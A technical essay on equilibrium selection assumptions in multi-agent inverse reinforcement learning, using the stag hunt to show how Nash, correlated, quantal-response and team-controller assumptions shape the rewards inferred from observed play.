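# Equilibrium selection assumptions in multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning

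## Games, equilibria and rewards inferred from play

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what an agent wants, represented as a reward function, from a record of what it does. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for the behavior that collects the most reward over time.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring rewards from behavior to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the quadratic cost behind it, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to infer utility functions from observations. Recovering the reward is useful because it lets one predict what the same agent would do after conditions change, while a copy of the behavior works only in the conditions where it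 was recorded.

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from the behavior of several agents who affect one another, such as bidders in an auction, or poachers and the rangers who patrol against them. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use financial trading to show when modeling the interaction is worthwhile. In a stock market with a great many traders whose activities largely cancel out, it is reasonable to treat the other traders as part of the environment and infer one trader's reward alone. When a few traders dominate the market, each allows for what the others might do, so a model that leaves this out is wrong. But interacting agents can often settle into more than one equilibrium (a stable pattern of play), and any method that infers their rewards has to assume, explicitly or implicitly,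 which one they were in.

### One agent and its many possible rewards

The usual setting for one agent is a Markov decision process. In state *s*, the agent picks an action *a*, receives a reward *r(s, a)* and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Its value is the expected discounted total reward, and an optimal policy has the highest value. In the simplest version of the inverse problem, the analyst assumes that the recorded policy is optimal and looks for rewards that make it so.

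Many reward functions always fit the same observed behavior. Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that an agent with zero reward may behave arbitrarily, and so may happen to behave just like an agent with real goals. More data does not remove this ambiguity, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as the set of rewards that a learning method could still converge to with infinite data.

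Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) called this problem degeneracy and proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it is still a heuristic, and the observed behavior does not guarantee that the agent's actual reward has the widest margin.

A different way out is to change the assumption about the agent. Suppose it chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. In a one-shot decision the logistic version of this rule is

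$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta r(a')}}.$$

The rationality parameter β measures how sharply choice follows reward: at β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at large β it nearly always takes the best action. Now a reward of zero predicts random choice and nothing else, so it no longer fits everything. Frequencies carry information too. Inverting the formula gives *r(a)* = (1/β) log π(a) + *c*, which leaves only the constant *c* undetermined, provided the analyst knows β. (If not, the scale is lost as well, since β and *r* enter only as a product.)

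With many states, more than a constant is missing. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function *v* of the state there is exactly one reward that produces the observed logistic policy and has *v* as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Since *v* is arbitrary, *n* states leave *n* numbers in the reward undetermined. An agent may head for a place because getting there is pleasant or because of what it can do afterwards, and its choices alone do not distinguish the two. In economics, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) obtained a closely related result for models of repeated choice, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents alongside the machine-learning one. Observing the same agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a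 constant, as Cao and colleagues also show, but few recordings include such variation.

### Two hunters

A Markov game extends the same setting to several players. Each player *i* has its own actions and its own reward *R*ᵢ, and both the rewards and the next state depend on what everyone does. With a single state and a single round, it becomes a one-shot game, whose payoffs can be written in a table. A well-known example is the stag hunt, given here with the payoffs from Lin and colleagues. Two hunters each choose stag or hare without seeing the other's choice. A hunter who chooses hare gets 1 whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses stag gets 2 if the other also chooses stag, and 0 otherwise.

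| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

"Optimal" has no plain meaning here, because the best choice depends on what the other hunter does. We instead use a solution concept, which is a rule for deciding which joint behavior counts as rational for given rewards. Three solution concepts matter most for what follows. The formulas below are for the one-shot case. In a longer game, the player's expected total reward from that point on replaces *R*ᵢ.

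A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, σ₁ for the first player and so on, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Writing σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except *i*, the condition is

$$R_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}) \ge R_i(a_i,\sigma_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a_i.$$

Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are equilibria. A hunter who switches alone from (stag, stag) lowers their payoff from 2 to 1, and one who switches alone from (hare, hare) lowers it from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each hunter chooses by tossing a fair coin, since stag and hare are then both worth 1 on average.

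In a correlated equilibrium the players need not act independently. It is a distribution *p* over joint actions, as if a shared signal told each player what to do, such that nobody gains by disobeying:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[R_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - R_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i, a_i, a_i'.$$

Hunters who go for stag on clear mornings and hare on cloudy ones are playing a correlated equilibrium. If half the mornings are clear, each hunter's expected payoff is 1.5. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a game has at least as many correlated equilibria as Nash equilibria. This game has infinitely many correlated equilibria.

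A quantal response equilibrium carries the logistic rule over to games. Each player answers the others' mixed strategies with

$$\sigma_i(a_i) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R_i(a_i,\sigma_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\beta R_i(a_i',\sigma_{-i})\big)},$$

and all of these equations hold at once. The same reply comes out of a different description, in which a player maximizes expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy (the randomness) of its own strategy. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, model a follower this way, with η for β, and other authors write λ for the entropy weight 1/β.

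If the hunters have settled on hare, a record of their hunts could take two forms. In one, they hunt hare every time. In the other, each hunts hare with probability 0.929, independently of the other, which is a quantal response equilibrium at β = 3. With such a partner, the expected reward is 2 × 0.071 = 0.142 for stag and 1 for hare. The logistic rule turns that difference into odds of about 13 to 1 for hare, which is the same probability of 0.929.

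| Joint action | Always hare | Hare with probability 0.929 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hare | 100% | 86.3% |
| One stag, one hare | 0% | 13.2% |
| Both stag | 0% | 0.5% |

The noisy record is close to a Nash equilibrium but not exactly one. A hunter who stopped hunting the occasional stag would gain about 0.06 per hunt. This is the Nash gap, the most any one player could gain by deviating alone under the true rewards.

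### Why games add a second ambiguity

A single agent may have many optimal policies, but they all have the same value, so an analyst who knows the true reward can predict that value without knowing which optimal policy the agent follows. A policy that switches between optimal actions is also optimal. Neither property holds for the hunters. They can be in equilibrium when both hunt stag for 2 each or when both hunt hare for 1 each, so the true payoffs alone don't determine how they will fare. Combining one hunter's strategy from the first equilibrium with the other's from the second doesn't give an equilibrium either. If hunter 1 hunts stag while hunter 2 hunts hare, hunter 1 gets 0.

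Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this difference in values "the first fundamental difference" between the single-agent and multi-agent problems. It affects how to evaluate an inferred reward. For one agent, a natural test is to optimize the inferred reward and check whether the resulting policy earns as much as the demonstrator under the true reward. In a game that test can mislead, since two hunters who end up at (stag, stag) earn twice what the demonstrators earned and two who end up at the coin-toss equilibrium earn exactly the same. Freihaut and Ramponi instead use the Nash gap, which is zero at any equilibrium of the true game.

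Many methods score a candidate reward by how probable it makes the recorded behavior. That probability is well defined for one logistic agent, but not for a game with several equilibria. Lin and colleagues point out that in general games it is unclear how to specify the likelihood function. If the candidate reward is the true stag hunt payoffs and the recorded hunters always choose hare, the data have probability zero if one expects rational hunters to reach the stag equilibrium. Under the same payoffs, the data have probability one if one expects the hare equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bergerson's (2021) review of the field, counts the lack of any mechanism for choosing among outcomes as one of the practical limits of Nash equilibrium.

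### Three choices behind every inferred reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe how single-agent methods work. An analyst fixes a model of behavior, such as optimal or logistic choice. The model and the data determine the feasible reward set, which contains the rewards that fit. The analyst then needs a rule for choosing among them, because rewards that fit the recorded environment equally well can imply different behavior in a new one. The analyst may pick any reward in the set, guard against the worst one, or average over all of them.

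In a game, the model of behavior needs both a solution concept and a selection assumption. The selection assumption determines which of several equilibria the method treats as the one the players played. The analyst also needs a rule for picking one reward. In one problem that Lin and colleagues solve, the solution concept is Nash equilibrium, and the selection assumption is that the players have reached a coordination equilibrium, where every player gets the highest payoff the game could give it. Among the rewards that fit, the method picks the most probable under a Gaussian prior, which amounts to the one closest to the analyst's starting guess.

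Selection assumptions are seldom this visible. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) compares seven methods, including its own, by solution concept: three assume correlated equilibrium, one cooperative play, one Nash equilibrium, one a logistic model of players responding to one another, and one covers several concepts. The comparison has no column for selection, although Fu and colleagues note that the logistic method requires the game to have a unique equilibrium. This requirement is also a selection assumption, because it replaces a choice by the algorithm with a condition on the game. The analyst may have no way to check that condition, since doing so would require knowing the rewards.

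Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, observe that most multi-agent methods resolve the ambiguity about rewards in advance, with a selection principle or a modeling assumption. They instead estimate the whole set of payoffs under which the observed strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This postpones the rule for picking a reward but still assumes Nash equilibrium as the solution concept.

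### What a wrong selection assumption can do

Suppose the coordination method is given a record in which both hunters always choose hare. It requires that no outcome be better for a hunter than (hare, hare), but under the true payoffs a shared stag gives each hunter 2 and a shared hare gives 1. The assumption therefore excludes the true reward, and more data cannot recover it. A good prior does not fix this. Even if the analyst's starting guess is exactly the true payoffs, with equal confidence in each entry, the closest payoffs that satisfy the requirement are 1.5 for both the shared stag (down from 2) and the shared hare (up from 1), with the rest unchanged.

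An assumption can also steer a method away from the true reward without ruling it out. Lin and colleagues also treat the case where the players reach the Nash equilibrium with the largest total reward. The constraints on the rewards are only the ordinary Nash inequalities, which the true payoffs satisfy. The assumption about totals affects only the objective, which prefers rewards that put the observed total close to the best total available (and prefers large rewards to small ones). Under the true payoffs, the hunters collect 2 between them when they could have had 4. Payoffs that make the hare pair the best outcome have no such shortfall, so this part of the objective favors them.

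Sometimes no reward fits the observed play. Suppose the analyst already knows that a hare is worth 1 and a lone stag hunter gets 0, and wants to infer only the value *x* of a shared stag, which must be more than 1. If the method assumes that hunters always find the better equilibrium, it predicts stag for every such *x*, so no value of *x* is consistent with hunters choosing hare. This is arguably the best of the bad outcomes, because the analyst learns that an assumption has failed. The logistic rule can also fail to fit, because it gives every action some probability, so no finite payoffs reproduce a hunter who never chooses stag. A fitting procedure will raise the estimated advantage of hare until some bound or penalty stops it, and the estimate then reflects that bound or penalty.

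A wrong selection assumption may do no harm. If hare were the better choice whatever the partner did, the game would have one equilibrium and every selection rule would give the same answer. The harm also depends on how the inferred payoffs are used. The coordination method's distorted payoffs, 1.5 for a shared stag and 1.5 for a shared hare, still correctly predict that a hunter whose partner keeps hunting hare will hunt hare too. But someone who used them to advise the pair would see no gain from switching to stag, and each hunter would keep forgoing a payoff of 1 on every hunt.

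## What a single observed equilibrium says about the rewards

The weakest assumption an analyst can make about the two hunters is that they have reached some Nash equilibrium. This keeps a solution concept but makes no selection assumption about which equilibrium they reached or how they got there. As a result, the analyst can infer very little about their payoffs.

### The rewards that fit

Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set of an observed equilibrium π as all the rewards under which π is an equilibrium:

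$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\Big\{R:\; V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)\;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s)\ \text{ for every player } i,\ \text{state } s \text{ and policy } \pi_i'\Big\}.$$

Here *V*ᵢ is player *i*'s value under the candidate reward *R*. The observed equilibrium can be any equilibrium of the true game, whether pure (each player always takes the same action in a given state) or mixed.

In an earlier preprint, Freihaut and Ramponi turn this definition into a formula for pure equilibria. A reward fits if one can write it as

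$$R_i(s,a) = V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s') - A_i(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}_E ,$$

where *V*ᵢ is any function of the state, *A*ᵢ is never negative, and the indicator **1**_E equals 1 when player *i* departs from its observed action while everyone else keeps to theirs. The freedom in *V*ᵢ is the one that already affects a single agent. *A*ᵢ is what player *i* would lose by deviating, and the data settle only that this isn't a gain.

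The formula is correct as long as the other players stick to their observed actions. When another player departs from theirs, the indicator is zero and the formula as printed allows no slack. For hunters who always choose hare, it would make a shared stag worth as much as a shared hare, which rules out the true payoffs. The definition doesn't require this, and the preprint's stag hunt example leaves these payoffs unconstrained. Adding an arbitrary number to *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) wherever another player departs from the observed action would fix the formula.

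Games add a further ambiguity to the single-agent problem, because a single observed equilibrium leaves most of a player's reward unconstrained. With two players and ten actions each, a player has 100 payoffs in every state. The observed equilibrium constrains only the ten in which the opponent takes its observed action, and the other 90 can take any value.

### Hunters who always choose hare

For the always-hare record, the whole content of the Nash assumption is one inequality per hunter. For hunter 1 it is

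$$R_1(\text{hare},\text{hare}) \ge R_1(\text{stag},\text{hare}),$$

with the first entry standing for hunter 1's own choice. The true payoffs, 1 and 0, satisfy it. So this assumption, unlike the coordination assumption of the previous section, does not exclude the truth. But both payoffs against a stag hunter are free, and so the record gives no information about the value of a shared stag.

Freihaut and Ramponi construct two misleading payoff tables for hunters who always choose stag. With the animals swapped, they fit the always-hare record:

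| Payoff to a hunter | True payoffs | Fits, but loses an equilibrium | Fits, but adds equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hare | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag, partner hunts hare | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hare, partner hunts stag | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both hunt stag | 2 | −1 | −10 |
| **Pure equilibria** | both hare; both stag | both hare | both hare; one of each, either way round |

Someone who relied on the middle table would tell the hunters that hare is best whatever the partner does. If someone used the right-hand table to train two new hunters, the pair could settle on one hunting stag and the other hare, since neither would gain by switching alone under the inferred payoffs. Under the true payoffs each would gain 1 by doing so, so the Nash gap is 1.

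### How the damage grows with the horizon

In a one-shot game, the damage is limited to one round. Freihaut and Ramponi's Proposition 3.4 shows how large it can get when it continues over many rounds. In its setup, one algorithm picks some non-constant reward from the feasible set, and another finds a Nash equilibrium of the game with that reward. There is a game in which the resulting policies have a Nash gap of order 1/(1−γ) under the true reward, even though the analyst observed a true equilibrium exactly and the chosen reward fits it. No larger order is possible, because total discounted rewards are at most of order 1/(1−γ).

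The proof uses two players who each choose A or B once. Their joint choice sends them to a state they never leave, where each collects a fixed reward in every later round. Their true payoffs form a "battle of the sexes", in which both want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Each pair of numbers lists player 1's reward first.

| First choices (player 1, player 2) | True reward now | True reward per later round | Inferred reward now | Inferred reward per later round |
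|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| B, B | 2, 3 | 1 | −2, −2 | −1 |
| A, B | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| B, A | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1 | 1 |

The analyst sees both players choose A. This is still an equilibrium under the inferred rewards, because a player who alone switched to B would get 2 now and 1 per round afterwards, as before.

The mismatch A, B is an equilibrium, and by symmetry so is B, A. At A, B, player 2 gains nothing by going back to A, since the two choices are tied. Player 1 gets −1 and then 1 per round, and would get −2 and then −1 per round by joining player 2 at B. The true equilibrium at B, B is no longer an equilibrium.

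In the true game, a mismatch gives both players zero reward in every round. A player who switched to match the other would get at least 2 immediately and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of at least 1 + 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the gap is 101 or 102, depending on the mismatch. If the second algorithm is equally likely to return each of the three inferred equilibria, the expected gap is at least 2/(3(1−γ)), or about 67.

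The proposition covers any algorithm that picks a non-constant reward, but the proof gives only one bad reward that an algorithm could pick. That example works only if player 2 is exactly indifferent between A and B when player 1 chooses A. Such ties can mislead with a single agent too, because an inferred reward that ties a good action with a bad one makes both optimal. In the stag hunt, a rule that required a strict margin at the observed equilibrium would never create a mismatched pure equilibrium, because one hunter would always strictly prefer to switch back to hare.

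The problem specific to games arises even without ties. Suppose the hunters have a third option, staying at home, which truly pays 0. Neither hunter is ever observed staying at home, so the observations don't constrain the payoffs when both do. A reward that fits the observations can set these payoffs to 100 while keeping a strict margin at (hare, hare). Two hunters trained on that reward may stay at home every day. With discount factor γ, each then loses the true return of 1/(1−γ) from hunting hare. No condition on the observed equilibrium alone can prevent this, because both hunters deviate at once and the Nash condition only covers deviations by one player.

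Freihaut and Ramponi also ran the construction numerically. They computed an equilibrium of the first round, used an inverse method to find a reward that fits it, and compared the equilibria under that reward with the true ones. Then they drew an equilibrium at random, measured its Nash gap in the original game, and averaged over 10,000 repetitions. The rewards inferred from a single Nash equilibrium did allow new equilibria that players could exploit in the original game. They label this game a stag hunt, though the payoffs in the proof are those in the table above. Their description allows any inverse method that returns a fitting reward, and the averages must depend on that choice, so the experiment is better evidence that the failure occurs than of how often it would.

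Another experiment by Freihaut and Ramponi was more favorable to the feasible set. Two agents cross a 3 × 3 grid to reach their goals, and the analyst picks the reward in that set with the largest margin at the observed equilibrium. They then changed the grid, in one case by adding an obstacle. Copying the recorded behavior left one agent unable to reach its goal, which gave the maximal Nash gap, while the inferred reward transferred better, especially with more samples. In the unchanged grid, copying could do better when samples were few. So a reward chosen from the feasible set by the margin rule can be useful in a simple environment.

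### Requiring every true equilibrium to survive

Fu and colleagues noted the limits of learning from one Nash equilibrium, and Freihaut and Ramponi extend the point from individual rewards to the whole feasible set. They therefore use a stricter definition, in which a reward is feasible only if *every* equilibrium of the true game is also an equilibrium under it.

For the stag hunt this helps a good deal. Keeping (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) gives two inequalities for hunter 1, and keeping the coin-toss equilibrium gives an equation:

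$$R_1(\text{stag},\text{stag})-R_1(\text{hare},\text{stag}) \;=\; R_1(\text{hare},\text{hare})-R_1(\text{stag},\text{hare}) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Matching the partner must be worth the same amount in both cases, as it is under the true payoffs (2 − 1 and 1 − 0). Neither misleading table above meets this condition. Unless the common difference is zero, hunter 1's best replies are the same as under the true payoffs.

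Even so, the equation does not determine whether the hunters would be better off hunting stag together. Suppose each hunter gets 1 if both hunt stag, 2 if both hunt hare, 1 for hunting stag alone, and 0 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag. These payoffs have the same three equilibria as the true ones, but now (hare, hare) is better for both hunters than (stag, stag). More generally, if we add to hunter 1's payoffs an amount that depends only on what hunter 2 does, hunter 1's choices do not change. Nash equilibrium depends only on how each player's payoff changes with that player's own choice, so no number of observed equilibria can reveal such an amount.

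The stricter definition is also hard to apply. It requires all the Nash equilibria of a game, and Freihaut and Ramponi point out that computing even one is intractable in a general Markov game. More fundamentally, the true equilibria depend on the true rewards, which the analyst is trying to find, and a pair of hunters who have settled on one equilibrium will never demonstrate the others. Freihaut and Ramponi mainly propose assuming entropy-regularized play instead, which a later section covers.

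### Estimating the set from a sample

So far the analyst has known the players' strategies exactly. In practice the analyst has only a finite record of play, and Barbara and colleagues ask how long that record must be. In their setting, two players with *n* actions each repeatedly play the same Nash equilibrium of an unknown one-shot game with payoffs between −1 and 1. The analyst sees only the actions and aims to estimate the whole feasible set to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. "Within ε" means that every payoff table in the estimated set has a counterpart in the true set whose entries each differ from its own by at most ε, and vice versa.

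For exact equilibria, this turns out to be impossible in general, and a two-by-two example is enough to see why. Put in terms of the hunt, suppose hunter 2 always goes for hare. If hunter 1 does too, hunter 1's payoffs need only satisfy the inequality given earlier. But suppose hunter 1 hunts stag with some tiny probability π. In an exact equilibrium, a player uses two actions only if they are worth the same, so the inequality becomes an equation:

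$$R_1(\text{hare},\text{hare}) = R_1(\text{stag},\text{hare}).$$

The feasible set has shrunk abruptly from half of the possible tables to a thin slice of them. A table with 1 for hare and −1 for a lone stag hunter fits the pure strategy, and every table in the slice differs from it by at least 1 in at least one entry. As π shrinks, that distance stays the same, but the two kinds of record become harder to tell apart. If hunter 1 goes for stag once in a thousand hunts, an analyst needs about 3,000 hunts to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen. At once in a million, the analyst needs about three million, so no single sample size is enough for every π.

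Barbara and colleagues get a finite answer by assuming that every action a player uses at all has probability at least π_min. The number of observations needed is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The term with π_min is the number of samples needed to see every action that is in use, and the term with ε is the number needed to measure how often each one occurs. A simple procedure achieves this rate. It counts the actions, treats the observed frequencies as the strategies, and returns every payoff table for which those strategies form an equilibrium, a set described by linear inequalities. Barbara and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can do much better.

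The procedure depends on π_min, but an analyst who has never seen a stag hunt can't tell from the record whether the hunters never choose stag or choose it less often than π_min allows. The procedure is also sensitive to recording errors. One stag wrongly entered in a long list of hares turns the inequality into an equation, which excludes the true payoffs from the set.

Freihaut and Ramponi avoid the difficulty in their sample bound by assuming the observed equilibrium is pure. One visit to each state is then enough to learn the strategies, and the rest of the data is used to learn how the states change. Their guarantee does not conflict with Proposition 3.4, because it compares each inferred reward with a suitable reward in the exact feasible set, which needn't be the players' actual reward.

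### Players who are only nearly in equilibrium

In the other record of the hunters, play is noisy and each chooses hare with probability 0.929. Since each hunter uses both actions, an analyst who assumes an exact Nash equilibrium must conclude that the two have equal expected reward. Suppose the analyst knows that a hare is worth 1 and a lone stag hunter gets 0. The partner hunts stag with probability 0.071, so a shared stag worth *x* must satisfy 0.071*x* = 1, which makes *x* about 14. The true value is 2, so the estimate is precise but badly wrong, whereas the always-hare record gave no information about *x*.

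Barbara and colleagues also treat approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than α by deviating alone. This tolerance removes the jump. In the two-by-two example, a hunter who chooses stag with probability π loses π times the advantage of hare, so that advantage can be at most α/π. When π is much smaller than α, the set of compatible rewards is therefore nearly the same as for a hunter who never chooses stag, whether the rare stag choices are experiments or clerical errors.

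For the noisy hunters, whose true Nash gap is about 0.06, the result depends heavily on α. In the hunters' own units, and leaving aside the cap on payoffs, an analyst who sets α = 0.07 finds that a shared stag is worth between 0.2 and 15. This range includes the true value but hardly narrows it down. With α = 0.05 the range is roughly 4 to 15, which excludes the true value. So α has to be at least as large as the players' actual error, which the analyst can't compute without knowing the payoffs.

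A small α also costs data. The number of observations needed is of order

$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\alpha},$$

and the simple tallying procedure attains this once ε is small compared with 1/√*n*. The factor 1/α comes from actions with probability near α, where a tiny change in frequency moves the boundary of the set. A straightforward error analysis would give 1/α². Barbara and colleagues improve on it by showing that the dangerous errors come only from groups of actions with a combined probability of at most α/2, and the observed frequency of something rare fluctuates little. As α goes to zero the requirement grows without limit, which fits the impossibility for exact equilibria.

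### Is the set too large to use?

Barbara and colleagues argue that an analyst who has the whole feasible set can later add assumptions the application justifies, such as symmetry of the game, or pick a central member of the set that is robust to error. Someone studying an auction or a pricing rule also benefits from knowing which conclusions hold for every payoff table in the set and which depend on the table chosen. For example, the coordination method gives a shared stag a value of 1.5, but the always-hare record is compatible with any value, so the 1.5 came from the method's assumption and prior, not from the hunters' behavior.

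The objection is that few interesting conclusions hold for every payoff table that fits the always-hare record. In all of them, a hunter whose partner always hunts hare loses nothing by hunting hare, but that only restates the record. We can't tell whether the hunters would still choose hares if hares became slightly less valuable, because the payoff for hare is well above the payoff for hunting stag alone in some of these tables and equal to it in others. Assuming symmetry doesn't help, because it only makes the two hunters' unknown payoffs the same.

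The objection currently seems decisive to me for training new agents, and Barbara and colleagues largely concede it. Training requires choosing one reward and then one equilibrium under that reward, and without further restrictions the resulting agents may perform arbitrarily badly in the true game.

More data can shrink the set of possible rewards only if it is a different kind of data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies a single-agent version in which several imperfect demonstrators each come with a declared level of suboptimality. Each demonstrator adds a linear constraint, so the set of rewards that satisfies all the constraints can only shrink as demonstrators are added. One of the paper's recovery guarantees requires no near-optimal demonstrator, only that the demonstrators together cover enough of the environment.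 A settled pair of hunters lacks that coverage. Watching them hunt hare another thousand times would repeat the inequality the analyst already has, whereas a new partner who hunts stag would add a new one.

Freihaut and Ramponi suggest shrinking the set another way, by looking for a reward under which the observed equilibrium is the *only* one. This would rule out the spurious equilibria of Proposition 3.4. But it is another selection assumption, this time about the game, and for the hunters it fails in the same way as the coordination assumption. The true stag hunt has three equilibria, so a method that requires exactly one can never return the true payoffs.

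## Treating the players as one team

The oldest way to settle which equilibrium the players reached is to assume that a central controller chose the joint action with the highest total reward. This reduces the problem to a single decision-maker, which seems to remove the ambiguity that games add. However, in a stag hunt where the players always choose hare, the assumption excludes the true payoffs, because under those payoffs hunting stag together would give a higher total reward.

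### A controller behind the traffic lights

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) introduces the problem with four traffic signals at neighboring intersections. Each signal is an agent with its own reward, and two of them are near a highway and have different priorities. The analyst sees only the density of cars at each signal and what the signal does, not the controller. The analyst uses the same observations to estimate how traffic responds, and must also know the weight *w*ᵢ that the controller gives each agent.

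Performance here means average reward per step, with no discounting. Let θᵢ be the amount by which agent *i*'s reward in each state exceeds its long-run average. The controller's reward is then θ = Σ *w*ᵢθᵢ. Call the observed joint action in every state *a*\*, and let *P* with a subscript be the table of transition probabilities under an action. The observed behavior is optimal if

$$(P_{a^*}-P_a)\,(I-P_{a^*})^{-1}\,\theta \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every other joint action } a.$$

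The inverse matrix adds up the rewards that follow from each state, and the difference in front of it compares where the two actions lead. To avoid the zero reward, the program maximizes the margin over the next best action, summed over states, minus a penalty on the size of θ, as in Ng and Russell.

The condition contains only the weighted total, so behavior alone can't show how that total divides among the agents. Natarajan and colleagues obtain individual rewards in a further step. If the weights are equal and the state splits into a separate part for each signal, the program splits too. Each signal then has 81 states, compared with about 43 million in the joint problem. But each smaller program is an ordinary single-agent problem, where the assumption about a controller has no effect. Lin and colleagues accordingly say that this approach does not deal with interactions among agents.

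The demonstrator in the experiment was a hand-written priority list for each signal. One penalty gave nonzero inferred rewards in only a few states, and another gave smooth rewards with smaller differences between states. A learner that optimized the inferred rewards agreed with the demonstrator increasingly often up to about 8,000 examples, then less often. A short workshop version of the paper lists five states in which the demonstrator always took one action and the learner took it only 30% to 43% of the time. The number of cars grew over time under the demonstrator's control but stayed nearly constant under the learner's.

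Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the learner found the correct reward, but I see the result as evidence that the demonstrator wasn't maximizing its supposed goal, because the learner did better at that goal. They also report that the priority lists favored one intersection and let traffic build up at the others. The workshop version has a cleaner test, in which a hand-coded central controller steers agents to the middle of a 5 × 5 grid. The learned values peak at the middle, as they should, but the assumption is true by construction in that test.

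### Hunters under a utilitarian controller

Lin and colleagues turn the team assumption into one of their five problems, which they call uCS-MIRL, for "utilitarian cooperative strategy". Their example is a basketball team that plays for total points and not for any one player's record. In a one-shot game the observed joint action must have the largest sum of rewards. In a Markov game the condition becomes

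$$(B_\pi - B_a)\,D_\pi\,(r_1+r_2)\;\ge\;0 \quad\text{for every joint action } a.$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ list the two players' rewards for every state and joint action. The matrix *D*_π converts them into long-run values, assuming the players follow the observed policy π after the current step. *B*_π averages these values over the observed strategies, and *B*_a picks out the value of the alternative *a*. The method uses a Gaussian prior to choose among the rewards that satisfy these linear constraints, as the coordination method does.

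Because these rewards depend on the joint action, the method applies directly to the stag hunt. (In Natarajan and colleagues' version, rewards depend only on the state, so their condition reduces to 0 ≥ 0 in a game with one state.) For the always-hare record, the constraint requires a shared hare to be worth at least as much in total as a shared stag. The true totals are 2 and 4, so more data cannot recover them. If the analyst knows that a hare is worth 1 and a lone stag hunter gets 0, the constraint limits the value of a shared stag to at most 1 per player. This excludes the true value of 2, whereas the Nash assumption alone did not restrict that value.

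The noisy record is a bigger problem for this method. A controller that maximizes the total payoff randomizes only among joint actions that tie for the highest total. All four joint actions occur in this record, so their totals would have to be equal. But with a hare worth 1 and a lone stag hunter getting 0, the total is 2 when both players hunt hare and 1 when they choose differently, whatever a shared stag is worth. The table shows what the method returns when no payoff is known for certain and the analyst's prior is centered on the true payoffs with equal confidence in each.

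| Joint action | True total | Inferred from always-hare | Inferred from noisy hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stag | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both hare | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the last column, each hunter gets 1 if both hunt stag and 1.5 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag. Hare is the better choice whatever the partner does, so the inferred game no longer has a coordination problem.

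For the always-hare record, the result is 1.5 per hunter for either shared catch, the same as under the coordination assumption, because the prior is symmetric. The team constraint applies only to the sum of the hunters' rewards, so a shared hare worth 3 to hunter 1 and nothing to hunter 2 fits equally well. With those rewards, a self-interested hunter 2 would go after stag alone if that were worth 1, so rewards that fit the team assumption need not make the observed play an equilibrium between self-interested players.

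Lin and colleagues tested the method on two small grid games in which two agents try to reach their goals. The normalized error in the recovered rewards was 0.0015 in one game and 0.0002 in the other. Treating the second agent as part of the environment gave an error of about 0.06, and a method that assumes only Nash equilibrium gave about 0.10. The demonstrations came from an algorithm that maximizes the agents' total reward, so the comparison shows how much the team assumption helps when it is true.

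### When one controller is a fair description

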